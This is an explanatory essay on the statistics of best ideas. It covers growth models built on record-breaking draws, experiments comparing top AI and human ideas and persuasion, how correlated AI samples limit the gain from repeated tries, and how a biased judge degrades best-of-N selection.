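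The model's explanation for patents works with any continuous distribution. After n independent draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. Suppose that researchers have made a million draws for a product and that the total is growing by 4 per cent a year. Over the next year they will make 40,000 draws, which will produce about 0.04 records on average. When the total reaches ten million, they will need 400,000 draws a year, or ten times as much research, to produce the same number of improvements.

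The size of each improvement depends on the tail. With a Pareto tail, a method that beats the record does so by the same average percentage however high the record is. The best method's productivity grows as n^(1/α), so if n grows by 4 per cent a year and α is 4, productivity grows by about 1 per cent a year indefinitely.

The best result grows more slowly with the number of draws when the tail is thinner. If the tail is Pareto with α = 4, each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best result by about 5.6. If the tail is exponential, each increase adds the same 6.9 units, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. If the tail is normal, the amount added also shrinks each time.

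Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) derives steady growth without assuming a Pareto tail. Jones was dissatisfied with that assumption, partly because economists also use steady growth to explain Pareto distributions, which makes the argument circular. In his model, new ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make about a million.

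If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the best of the 2^N recipes possible with N ingredients has a quality of roughly ln(2^N), or 0.69N. The best recipe therefore improves at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients grows. With a normal curve, the best is roughly √(2 · 0.69N), so it improves at about half that rate. In both cases, the best recipe improves at a steady percentage rate if the number of ingredients grows at one. A Pareto tail would make growth accelerate without limit.

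| | Kortum | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| What grows steadily | The number of draws | The number of ingredients |
| Number of ideas to choose from | The draws made so far | 2^N for N ingredients |
| Tail needed for steady growth | Pareto | Thin, such as exponential or normal |
| Most demanding assumption | The tail stays Pareto far beyond any idea yet found | Researchers can find the best of all the combinations |

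Jones's assumption that researchers can find the best combination is hard to meet literally, because 300 ingredients make about 2 × 10^90 recipes, far more than anyone could test one by one. If the number of recipes researchers could examine grew by only a few per cent a year, a thin tail would again make growth slow down. The simple calculation also treats recipes as independent draws, but recipes that differ by one ingredient are likely to be similar in quality, so the effective number of tries is lower than 2^N.

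Kortum's assumption is hard to check because it concerns ideas better than any that people have had. Both models can produce steady growth, so an economy's steady growth can't show which tail its ideas have.

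## Experiments comparing AI ideas with the best human ideas

Since 2023, several research groups have given AI systems and people the same creative task and compared their best ideas as well as their average ones. The best ideas came from AI systems in some of these experiments and from people in others. AI systems have improved over that time, but the results also depend on how many ideas each side produced, how the researchers picked them, and what the judges scored.

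### Two early contests with different winners at the top

In *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (2023), Girotra, Meincke and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from OpenAI's GPT-4. They drew the student ideas at random from a 2021 course on product design, before such AI tools were widely available. The task for both was to invent a physical product for college students that would sell for less than $50. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas from these instructions alone and half from the instructions plus seven well-received student ideas.

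College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Each idea received about 20 ratings. The average probability was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas, 46.8 per cent for those GPT-4 produced without examples, and 49.3 per cent for those it produced after seeing examples.

GPT-4's lead was much more striking among the best ideas. According to *Automating creativity*, a post by a Wharton colleague of the researchers, GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40. That put 17.5 per cent of its ideas in the top tenth, against 2.5 per cent of the students'. If the quality of both sets of ideas were normally distributed with the same spread, GPT-4's average would have to be about 1 SD higher to produce that split. Its ideas varied more in quality than the students', so a smaller lead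 in the average would have been enough.

Each idea's score is rough because it averages only 20 answers. If answers about one product have an SD of 30 points, their average has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the gap between the students and GPT-4. Some of the top 40 ideas must have been lucky. But this luck helps both sides equally, so it can't explain why GPT-4 had seven times as many ideas in the top 40 as the students.

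Better writing might explain the AI ideas' advantage, since the buyers saw only descriptions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), from a larger project by most of the same researchers, again reports that AI ideas are seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top 10 per cent. It finds that more persuasive pitching does not account for the advantage, and that the AI's ideas are less novel.

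A weaker point of the study is that its human ideas came from students. Girotra and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that GPT-4 is better than the best professional innovators. They claim only that it is better than many of them and probably better than the average one.

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, recruited a more varied group of people and got a different result for the best ideas. They held an online contest for business ideas that reduce waste and reuse materials, paying $10 for each entry and $1,000 for the best. Of the 310 entries, 125 were usable. The researchers randomly chose 54 of these, along with 180 solutions from GPT-4, and asked 300 people with some knowledge of or experience in the field to rate them. Each rated ten AI solutions and three human ones.

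The averages and SDs in the table come from a preprint by Boussioux and colleagues. Value is the average of the environmental and financial value ratings. The last two rows are estimates that assume normal distributions and 54 solutions on each side.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty (SD) | 3.51 (0.51) | 3.39 (0.37) |
| Average value (SD) | 3.35 (0.34) | 3.52 (0.23) |
| Expected highest novelty | 4.67 | 4.24 |
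| Expected highest value | 4.12 | 4.04 |

The human solutions were slightly more novel on average and also varied more in novelty, and both differences raise the expected novelty of the best human solutions. GPT-4 would need about 2,000 independent tries to match the most novel of 54 human solutions.

For value, GPT-4's solutions had the higher average, but human solutions varied more. Given these figures, the best human solution should overtake GPT-4's best once each side has about 11 tries, though the gap stays small. Consistent with this pattern, AI solutions were about as likely as human ones to get the top rating for value, but 7.4 percentage points less likely to get it for novelty.

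The preprint also reports a direct measure of the tails, but this is weaker evidence than the difference in SDs. Boussioux and colleagues calculated a Hill estimate of 37.8 for the novelty of human solutions and 35.5 for GPT-4's, and they treat the higher figure as a sign that people's solutions reached more extreme novelty. But they describe the estimate as a Pareto index, and a higher Pareto index means a thinner tail. The ratings also have a maximum, so neither tail can be Pareto.

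The true difference in spread is probably larger than the observed one. Each solution received about 17 ratings. If individual ratings of one solution have an SD of 1, the error in its average rating has an SD of about 0.24, which inflates the spread for both people and GPT-4. Subtracting the variance of that error leaves an SD of novelty of about 0.45 for people and 0.28 for GPT-4, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.4.

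The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more original by telling it, for half of its solutions, to make each answer different from the ones before. This raised its average novelty from 3.30 to 3.47, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human average. Even so, these solutions were 5.9 percentage points less likely than human ones to get the top rating for novelty.

### Research ideas before and after the work

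In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote new research ideas, and reviewers scored these and an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas to be more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

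The AI's ideas had already gone through heavy selection. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that the system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. The best of 4,000 independent ideas should be about 3.6 SD above the average. If the ranker's judgements correlated at only 0.3 with the reviewers', its first choice would still be about 1.1 SD above the system's average. The gain was probably smaller, because one model's ideas tend to be alike. The experts may also have rejected many ideas before writing one down, but nobody counted the rejected ideas.

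In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores changed, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

| Score | Change for human ideas | Change for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
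| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. The experts' lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the follow-up is stronger evidence that the AI's advantage disappeared than that people's ideas were better.

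Selection noise could produce this kind of fall in scores. If the ranker favours ideas that sound impressive, and reviewers of proposals do too, the AI's ideas would start with inflated scores that fall once reviewers see the experimental results. The experts' ideas did not go through the ranker, so their scores would be less inflated and would fall less. The fall could also have other causes, such as proposals that leave out practical difficulties.

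### A model's average against the top of a crowd

The Divergent Association Task is a short creativity test in which test-takers name ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. Software estimates the distance in meaning between each pair of words, based on how people use them in text. The score is the average distance multiplied by 100.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of a range of AI models, using 500 answers from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's Gemini Pro roughly matched it. Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and the small model Vicuna scored lower. In a wider set of models, several more beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top half of people. The models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.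 GPT-4 dated from 2023, and the newest model in the set from June 2025.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that a gap persists between AI and the most creative people. But their comparison favours people, because they compared each model's average with the average of people they had picked for their high scores.

Some people reach the top half because they had a good day or happened to think of a good word. On a normal curve, the top half averages 0.80 SD above the overall mean. If scores on two sittings correlated at 0.7, the same people would average only 0.56 SD above the mean on the second. GPT-4 did best at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. Its average of 85.6 was then higher than 72 per cent of human scores, which corresponds to 0.58 SD above the mean. Retesting the top half could therefore remove their lead over GPT-4, although the top tenth would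 still be well ahead, at about 1.2 SD.

The models were also not scored on their own best answers. The next table compares top scores selected in the same way from people and from a hypothetical AI system. The system has GPT-4's average of 0.58 SD, and its answers are assumed to vary half as much as people's.

| Scores compared | People (SD) | AI system (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.00 | 0.58 |
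| Average of the top half | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of the top quarter | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Average of the top tenth | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Expected best of 500 | 3.04 | 2.10 |

When both are treated equally, the AI system scores higher than people in the top half but lower from the top quarter upwards. The study's conclusion about the most creative people could therefore be correct, but an AI average isn't enough to establish it. Whether it is correct depends on how much each model's scores vary, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues observed that models with lower averages tended to vary more.

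The average score of the top tenth is far below the best person's score. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.75 SD above the mean, while the best of 100,000 people should be about 4.4 SD above it.

The human sample also affects the result. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier comparison with GPT-4, reported a human mean of 76.95 on the same task, with an SD of 6.13. If scores were normally distributed with those values, a score of 85.6 would beat 92 per cent of people instead of 72 per cent. The two studies may have recruited different kinds of people or measured word distances differently.

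Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on haikus and film synopses. The human texts covered a wider range of meanings on average. The researchers suggest that the people who wrote these texts were probably skilled writers, unlike the general public who took the word test.

### AI teams and human teams

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and more practical problems. They recruited 462 people, more than half of them students, and put them in 114 teams of three or six. Each team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea for each of three problems, such as reducing plastic waste or keeping employees from leaving. The teams produced 341 valid ideas.

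Each AI team consisted of several copies of GPT-4.1, several copies of o3, or a mixture of o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models in a team discussed the problem and settled on an idea. The AI teams produced 4,541 ideas. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

| | Human teams | AI teams |
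|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Average usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Average creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| 95th percentile of creativity | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Average of the top 5 per cent | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best idea | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The averages for creativity are 1.5 SD apart, which implies an SD of about 0.097. Nearly all of the difference comes from novelty, where people had beaten GPT-4 in the earlier contest for business ideas.

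The AI teams had 13 times as many tries, which must have raised their best score but can't explain their lead. The 95th percentile of the AI scores was 0.47 and the best human score was 0.48, so almost one AI idea in 20 scored higher than the best human idea. A random sample of only 60 AI ideas would have a 95 per cent chance of including one above 0.47.

The normal curve underestimates the best idea from both the human teams and the AI teams. With an SD of 0.097, it predicts a best score of about 0.43 for the human teams and 0.65 for the AI teams, but the actual best scores were 0.48 and 0.77. Multiplying two ratings would be expected to produce a longer upper tail, because an idea that does well on both gets a disproportionately high score.

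Before the judging, GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in about 100 words of plain prose. This made it hard for the judges to recognise AI writing, but it meant that one of the competing models had reworded all the human ideas. The human teams were ordinary volunteers who received £15 for about an hour. Their best idea is the best of 341 quick suggestions, so it is weak evidence of what experts could produce in a month.

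Discussion helped some models more than others. A single copy of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.253, and teams of copies averaged between 0.212 and 0.308, depending on the discussion format. Hu and colleagues compared the single copy with the best format, which favours teams, because chance probably raised the best format's score a little. The evidence that teams do better is stronger for o3 at its highest reasoning setting, where every format scored at least 0.322 and the single copy scored 0.306.

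### Champions with a second test

In persuasion, researchers have compared AI with people of proven skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured how much more these conversations shifted opinions than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6.

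The researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented members of the public, and invited roughly the top 10 per cent to the main experiment. The winners faced new participants in that experiment, so lucky results from the tournament did not count towards their scores. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They offered prizes of up to £1,000.

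| Human group | Number of people | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters uses only their own experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments, so the rows don't all imply the same score for the AI.)

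The tournament winners did better than random members of the public even with new participants, so the tournament had selected for real skill. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

An AI average that beats selected champions is much stronger evidence than one that loses to them, because the selection favours people. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether any individual was better than the AI. After allowing for luck, the best person moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Without that allowance, three of the 318 estimates (some debaters had two) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

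The experiment leaves open whether the most persuasive person alive could beat the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each group. For the tournament winners, the curve gave a new person a 0.09 per cent chance of beating the AI, so about 4,500 out of five million people of their standard would do so. For the elite debaters, the fitted standard deviation between individuals was zero, so the researchers used 0.7 points, a value pooled across the groups. With that standard deviation, even the best of eight billion such debaters would reach only about 12.8 points and lose. Neither standard deviation is a sound basis for predicting the far tail, because the winners' comes from only 87 people with about 11 conversations each and the debaters' comes largely from people in other groups.

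The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI is therefore more persuasive in an ordinary text chat, but the experiment provides no evidence that it can argue better than a champion in 50 words.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

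### What a fair comparison would equalise

The number of tries is the simplest thing to equalise. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, a study of 35 models on the word test, used 700 answers from each model to match the size of its human sample. But equal tries are not always the right standard. Girotra and colleagues estimate that someone using GPT-4 can produce 200 ideas in 15 minutes, while a person working alone produces about five. The best of 200 draws is on average 1.6 SD further above the mean than the best of five. A company with a deadline should count that advantage, but a psychologist studying which side has better ideas should remove it. Researchers could report results both for equal tries and for equal time.

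Researchers should also apply the same kind of selection to people and AI. They can score every output, or let each side submit its favourite from the same number of tries. If they select people for talent, they should test those people again, as in the persuasion experiments, and also choose the AI's model and instructions in an earlier trial. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the donation experiment by using the model that had performed best in their previous experiments.

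A second panel of judges can remove the luck from the top scores. If each panel's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and the panels make independent errors, the correlation between the two panels' scores is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The first panel's top-rated idea out of 200 will then average 2.75 SD above the mean on that panel's scale but only 1.76 SD on the second panel's. For the best of 4,000, the averages are about 3.6 and 2.3. The drop is greater for the larger set, so using the same panel to pick and score the best ideas exaggerates the lead of whichever side produced more ideas.

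An experiment comparing AI ideas with the best human ideas needs participants who are likely to have such ideas, with enough time and their usual tools. Blind judging and a common format also matter, but they can't correct for an unsuitable human sample.

### Scores that can miss a great idea

Even a fair contest can compare only the qualities its judges score. The word test rewards unrelated words, whether or not they are useful. GPT-4 scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told it to choose words with different origins, a strategy unlikely to help anyone design a product. Their measures of writing also gave conflicting results. People's synopses covered a wider range of meanings than the AI's but scored lower on a measure of how varied and unpredictable the text was.

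Purchase intent is arguably a better measure of value. Girotra and colleagues cite Kornish and Ulrich, who found that the average intent of about 15 potential customers was the best single predictor of a product's success. But averaging favours products with wide appeal. A desk lamp scores 50 per cent if everyone answers "might or might not" when asked about buying it. A practice mute for cellos scores only 10 per cent if a tenth of people would definitely buy it and the rest definitely wouldn't, though it may well sell more. Girotra and colleagues report that their results hold under other weightings that give extra credit for strong intent, which makes the comparison between students and GPT-4 safer, but the weighting could still change which idea ranks best.

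The purchase score also can't exceed 100 per cent, so the best idea must score less than three times the students' average of 40.4. But if product profits have a heavy tail, that idea may earn a thousand times as much as a typical one.

Carrying out the ideas measures their quality more directly but requires far more resources. It is also an inefficient way to find rare successes. If one research idea in 1,000 is outstanding and reviewers can't recognise it in advance, a study that carries out 43 ideas has only about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

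## What repeated sampling from one AI model adds

An AI system can attempt the same task a million times, which no person could do. How much this improves its best output depends on how much its attempts vary in quality.

### Deriving the gain from similar tries

Suppose a company asks a model for slogans for many products. For some products the model's usual approach works and nearly all its slogans are good, while for others nearly all are poor. A slogan's quality then has one part shared with every other slogan for the same product and one part of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two slogans for the same product. Quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 across all products.

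1. The quality of slogan i can be written as √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ. S is the shared part and eᵢ is the slogan's own part. Both have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and they are independent. The variances add up to ρ + (1 − ρ), or 1, and two slogans for one product have a correlation of ρ because they have only S in common.
2. S is the same for every slogan for a product, so the best slogan is the one with the highest e. Its quality is √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · (the highest e).
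3. S averages 0 across products, and the highest of N independent values of e averages m(N), the expected maximum of N standard draws. The best slogan therefore averages √(1 − ρ) · m(N).

The best of 1,000 slogans averages 3.24 SD above the mean when ρ = 0, but only √0.2 × 3.24, or 1.45 SD, when ρ = 0.8. The best of eight independent tries averages 1.42 SD, so the 1,000 correlated tries are equivalent to about eight independent ones.

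| Correlation (ρ) | Best of 1,000 (SD) | Effective number of tries | Best of 1 million (SD) | Effective number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 4.86 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 56 | 3.44 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 8 | 2.17 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 2 to 3 | 1.09 | 4 to 5 |

At ρ = 0.8, a thousand times as many tries increases the effective number of tries only about fivefold. As with groups of people who have something in common, the correction applies only if the SD includes the shared part of the variation, here the differences between products.

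Results also vary widely between products around the average of 1.45 SD. For about one product in 18, the model's approach is so poor that the best of the 1,000 slogans would be worse than the average slogan across all products.

Using several models could help. If ten models each made 100 tries, with ρ = 0.8 within each model and no correlation between models, the best of the same 1,000 tries would average about 2.5 SD above the mean, as good as the best of about 100 independent tries. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same products.

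### Counting one model's ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* directly counts the repeats among the 4,000 ideas its AI system generated per topic. Si and colleagues gave the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them. They then turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8.

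By this rule, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* found about 200 distinct ideas among the 4,000, or 5 per cent. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off. If duplicates are equally good, the best idea should be about 2.7 SD above the mean, instead of the 3.6 SD expected if all 4,000 were distinct. A ranker whose judgements correlate at 0.3 with quality would pick an idea about 0.8 SD above the mean.

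The levelling off suggests that the model could generate only a little over 200 distinct ideas on each topic. Kornish and Ulrich's estimates for groups of students ranged from about 1,100 to 2,700, but their topics were broader and people, not software, identified the duplicates.

The rule may also exaggerate repetition, because each idea had to differ from every earlier one. If one in a hundred pairs of different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, and these false matches occurred independently, a new idea compared with 300 earlier ones would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false match. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't show how often false matches occurred.

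### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether switching models brings new ideas. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

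Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different requests is too low a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, with 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeding 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

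Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly in 750 metaphors about time, which they collected from 15 models. Of these, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but most were so rare that the variety was equivalent to about six equally common ones. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two. Time was among the least varied of their 12 topics.

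Rewording the request to ask for the work of a poet known for startling imagery spread the answers' embeddings much more widely. But the number of different ideas, measured as the equivalent number of equally common ideas and averaged over the topics, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Neither study shows whether people would repeat themselves as much, and people have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Two other studies have human data. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after accounting for the structure of the answers.

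In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tried to make AI models give more varied answers. They collected metaphors from native and non-native English speakers, then instructed three models to answer as people with the same ages, education, first languages and other characteristics. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every human set, including one from people who had used AI to find ideas. The most varied AI set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75 per cent of the variety of the metaphors that people wrote without AI.

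Having the models write in other languages and translate the results narrowed the gap without closing it, and so did raising the temperature. GPT-4o mini went beyond the limit that the other models reached, but a seventh of its words were then gibberish.

ρ concerns quality, so none of these similarities measures it. Two proofs can have almost the same wording even though one contains a fatal error, and two very different slogans can be equally dull. The studies make independence implausible, but calculating an effective number of tries would require scores for many outputs on many tasks.

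### How many people ten answers are worth

In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) directly scored the quality of answers to 13 creative tasks, such as improving a bicycle or writing a story from emojis. The human answers came from 467 people in China sitting an entrance exam for a master's degree, which gave them a good reason to try hard. The AI answers came from five models available in 2023.

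The researchers mixed ten answers from one model with answers from randomly chosen people, and increased the number of people until each side supplied half of the ten best answers. On average, ten answers from GPT-4 or Claude matched those of ten people, and ten from GPT-3.5 matched those of eight. Beyond the first ten, each additional person was equivalent to about two more AI answers.

| Kind of task | AI answers per additional person |
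|---|---|
| Problem solving | 0.8 |
| Listing many ideas | 1.9 |
| Creative writing | More than 7 |
| All tasks | 1.9 |

When ten AI answers are pooled with ten human answers, the ten best are the top half of the pool. The first result is therefore weak evidence about the tail, and is what one would expect from models that ranked near the middle of the human group. With 50 AI answers and roughly 30 human ones, the ten best are the top eighth, and AI answers are less common among them. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the answers, the models had produced about half of the answers to most tasks but only a third of the top ten.

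This is the pattern to expect if AI answers have a similar average to people's but vary less. The AI answers were in fact more alike than people's. Raising the temperature made them more varied but didn't consistently make them more creative.

Newer models might do better because their average is higher. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, found that AI teams averaged 1.5 SD above human teams. With that lead, a system that always gave an answer of average AI quality would match the best of about nine human ideas. Repeating the same answer is therefore only a small disadvantage in a small contest if that answer is good enough.

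Repetition can also affect people who work with AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a Penn State University experiment that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. In one task, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. The human pairs produced about ten uses per object and the human–AI pairs about 12, but the human pairs' ideas varied more, and this advantage grew as they worked.

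The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. The AI's ideas seemed more original at first, but not after the researchers controlled for length. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, having 12 ideas instead of ten raises the expected quality of the best one by only 0.09 standard deviations. Ten ideas would do as well if their quality varied 6 per cent more. But the researchers measured how much the ideas differed in meaning, so their results can't be used to tell which pairs had the more useful best idea.

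### Problems with checkable answers

Repeated sampling is most useful when a computer can check each answer, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests, because a single success is then enough. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows.

The average over many problems can fall much more slowly. Suppose the chance of success per try is 10 per cent on an easy problem, 0.1 per cent on a hard one and 0.001 per cent on a very hard one.

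| Tries | Easy solved | Hard solved | Very hard solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each hundredfold increase in tries lets the model solve another problem, so its average success rate rises steadily. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found such gains over a wide range of sample sizes, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributed them to the mix of easy and hard problems.

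The average failure rate follows a power law if there are enough very hard problems. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C · p^(b−1), where C is a constant and a smaller b means more very hard problems. For large k, only problems with a small p remain unsolved, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). The average failure rate is then approximately

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−pk) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

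where Γ is the gamma function. Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, but their average falls as a power of k.

For example, if the density is 0.3 · p^(−0.7) for p between 0 and 1, a single try succeeds 23 per cent of the time on average. Ten tries leave 44 per cent of problems unsolved, and each further tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the number left. If every problem had the same 23 per cent chance, ten tries would leave only 7 per cent. The results differ because a problem that is hard for the model is hard on every try, so the tries have a shared part, as the slogans did.

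A power law observed up to 1,000 tries might not continue. If no problem has a p below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate will start to fall exponentially once the number of tries is well above 10,000. If the model can't solve some problems at all, the failure rate will level off. A thousand failures in a row on one problem are compatible with any p from zero to about 0.3 per cent, so they don't show whether the model needs more tries or can't solve it at all.

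A headline result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI counted two solutions within a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts, on a set of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The larger count would overstate the benefit of repeated sampling if the additional attempts also used different models or methods.

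When the answer is a number, the closest guess can also get gradually nearer to it as the number of guesses, k, grows. The rule that the squared error of the closest guess falls as 1/k² assumes that guesses near the truth are reasonably common. Halder and Pehlevan generalise the rule to k^(−2/(1+β)), where the chance that a guess lands within a small distance d of the truth shrinks as d^(1+β). Setting β = 0 gives 1/k² again, while β = 3 gives 1/√k, so halving the squared error takes four times as many guesses.

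### When the judge is wrong

Many tasks have no reliable way to check answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and a judge, often another AI model, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. Similarity between the answers and errors in the judge's scores each reduce the gain, and their effects multiply. With 1,000 tries, a correlation between tries of ρ = 0.8, and a perfect judge, the chosen answer would average 1.45 SD above the mean. If the judge's scores correlate at only 0.3 with quality among the model's answers, the average falls to 0.3 × 1.45, or 0.43 SD. That is less than the 0.56 SD gained by having a perfect judge pick the better of two independent answers.

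If answer quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed and the errors are random, extra tries still help a little, but if the errors are systematic, extra tries can do harm. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, a model's guesses are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 97 and an SD of 3, and the judge always prefers the largest number. The chosen guess then averages about 100 with four tries, but about 104.5 with 100 tries.

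| Guesses | Average of the chosen guess | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 18 |
| 5 | 100.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 101.6 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 104.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 106.7 | 46 |

At first the judge's bias offsets the model's tendency to guess too low. The result is best with five guesses, but with 100 it is already worse than with a single guess, and it keeps getting worse as more are added.

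Halder and Pehlevan derive the same behaviour for a judge that scores guesses by their distance from a wrong target. If the target is close enough to the truth, more guesses always help, but if it is far away, there is a best number of guesses. They also show that the most useful target is generally not the truth. They again found a best number of guesses in experiments where small language models attempted school mathematics problems and other models judged the answers.

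*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) explains why the harm grows with N. Under strong assumptions, including roughly normal scores, best-of-N sampling is equivalent to multiplying each answer's probability by exp(score / β), where β shrinks as N grows. For scores with an SD of 1, 1/β is approximately Cramér's corrected formula for the expected maximum of N draws, without the term in γ. A score 1 SD higher multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 4 with ten tries, about 23 with 1,000, and about 120 with a million. The choice therefore depends more and more on the score, including its errors. If a judge overrates long answers, a larger sample gives it longer answers to choose from.

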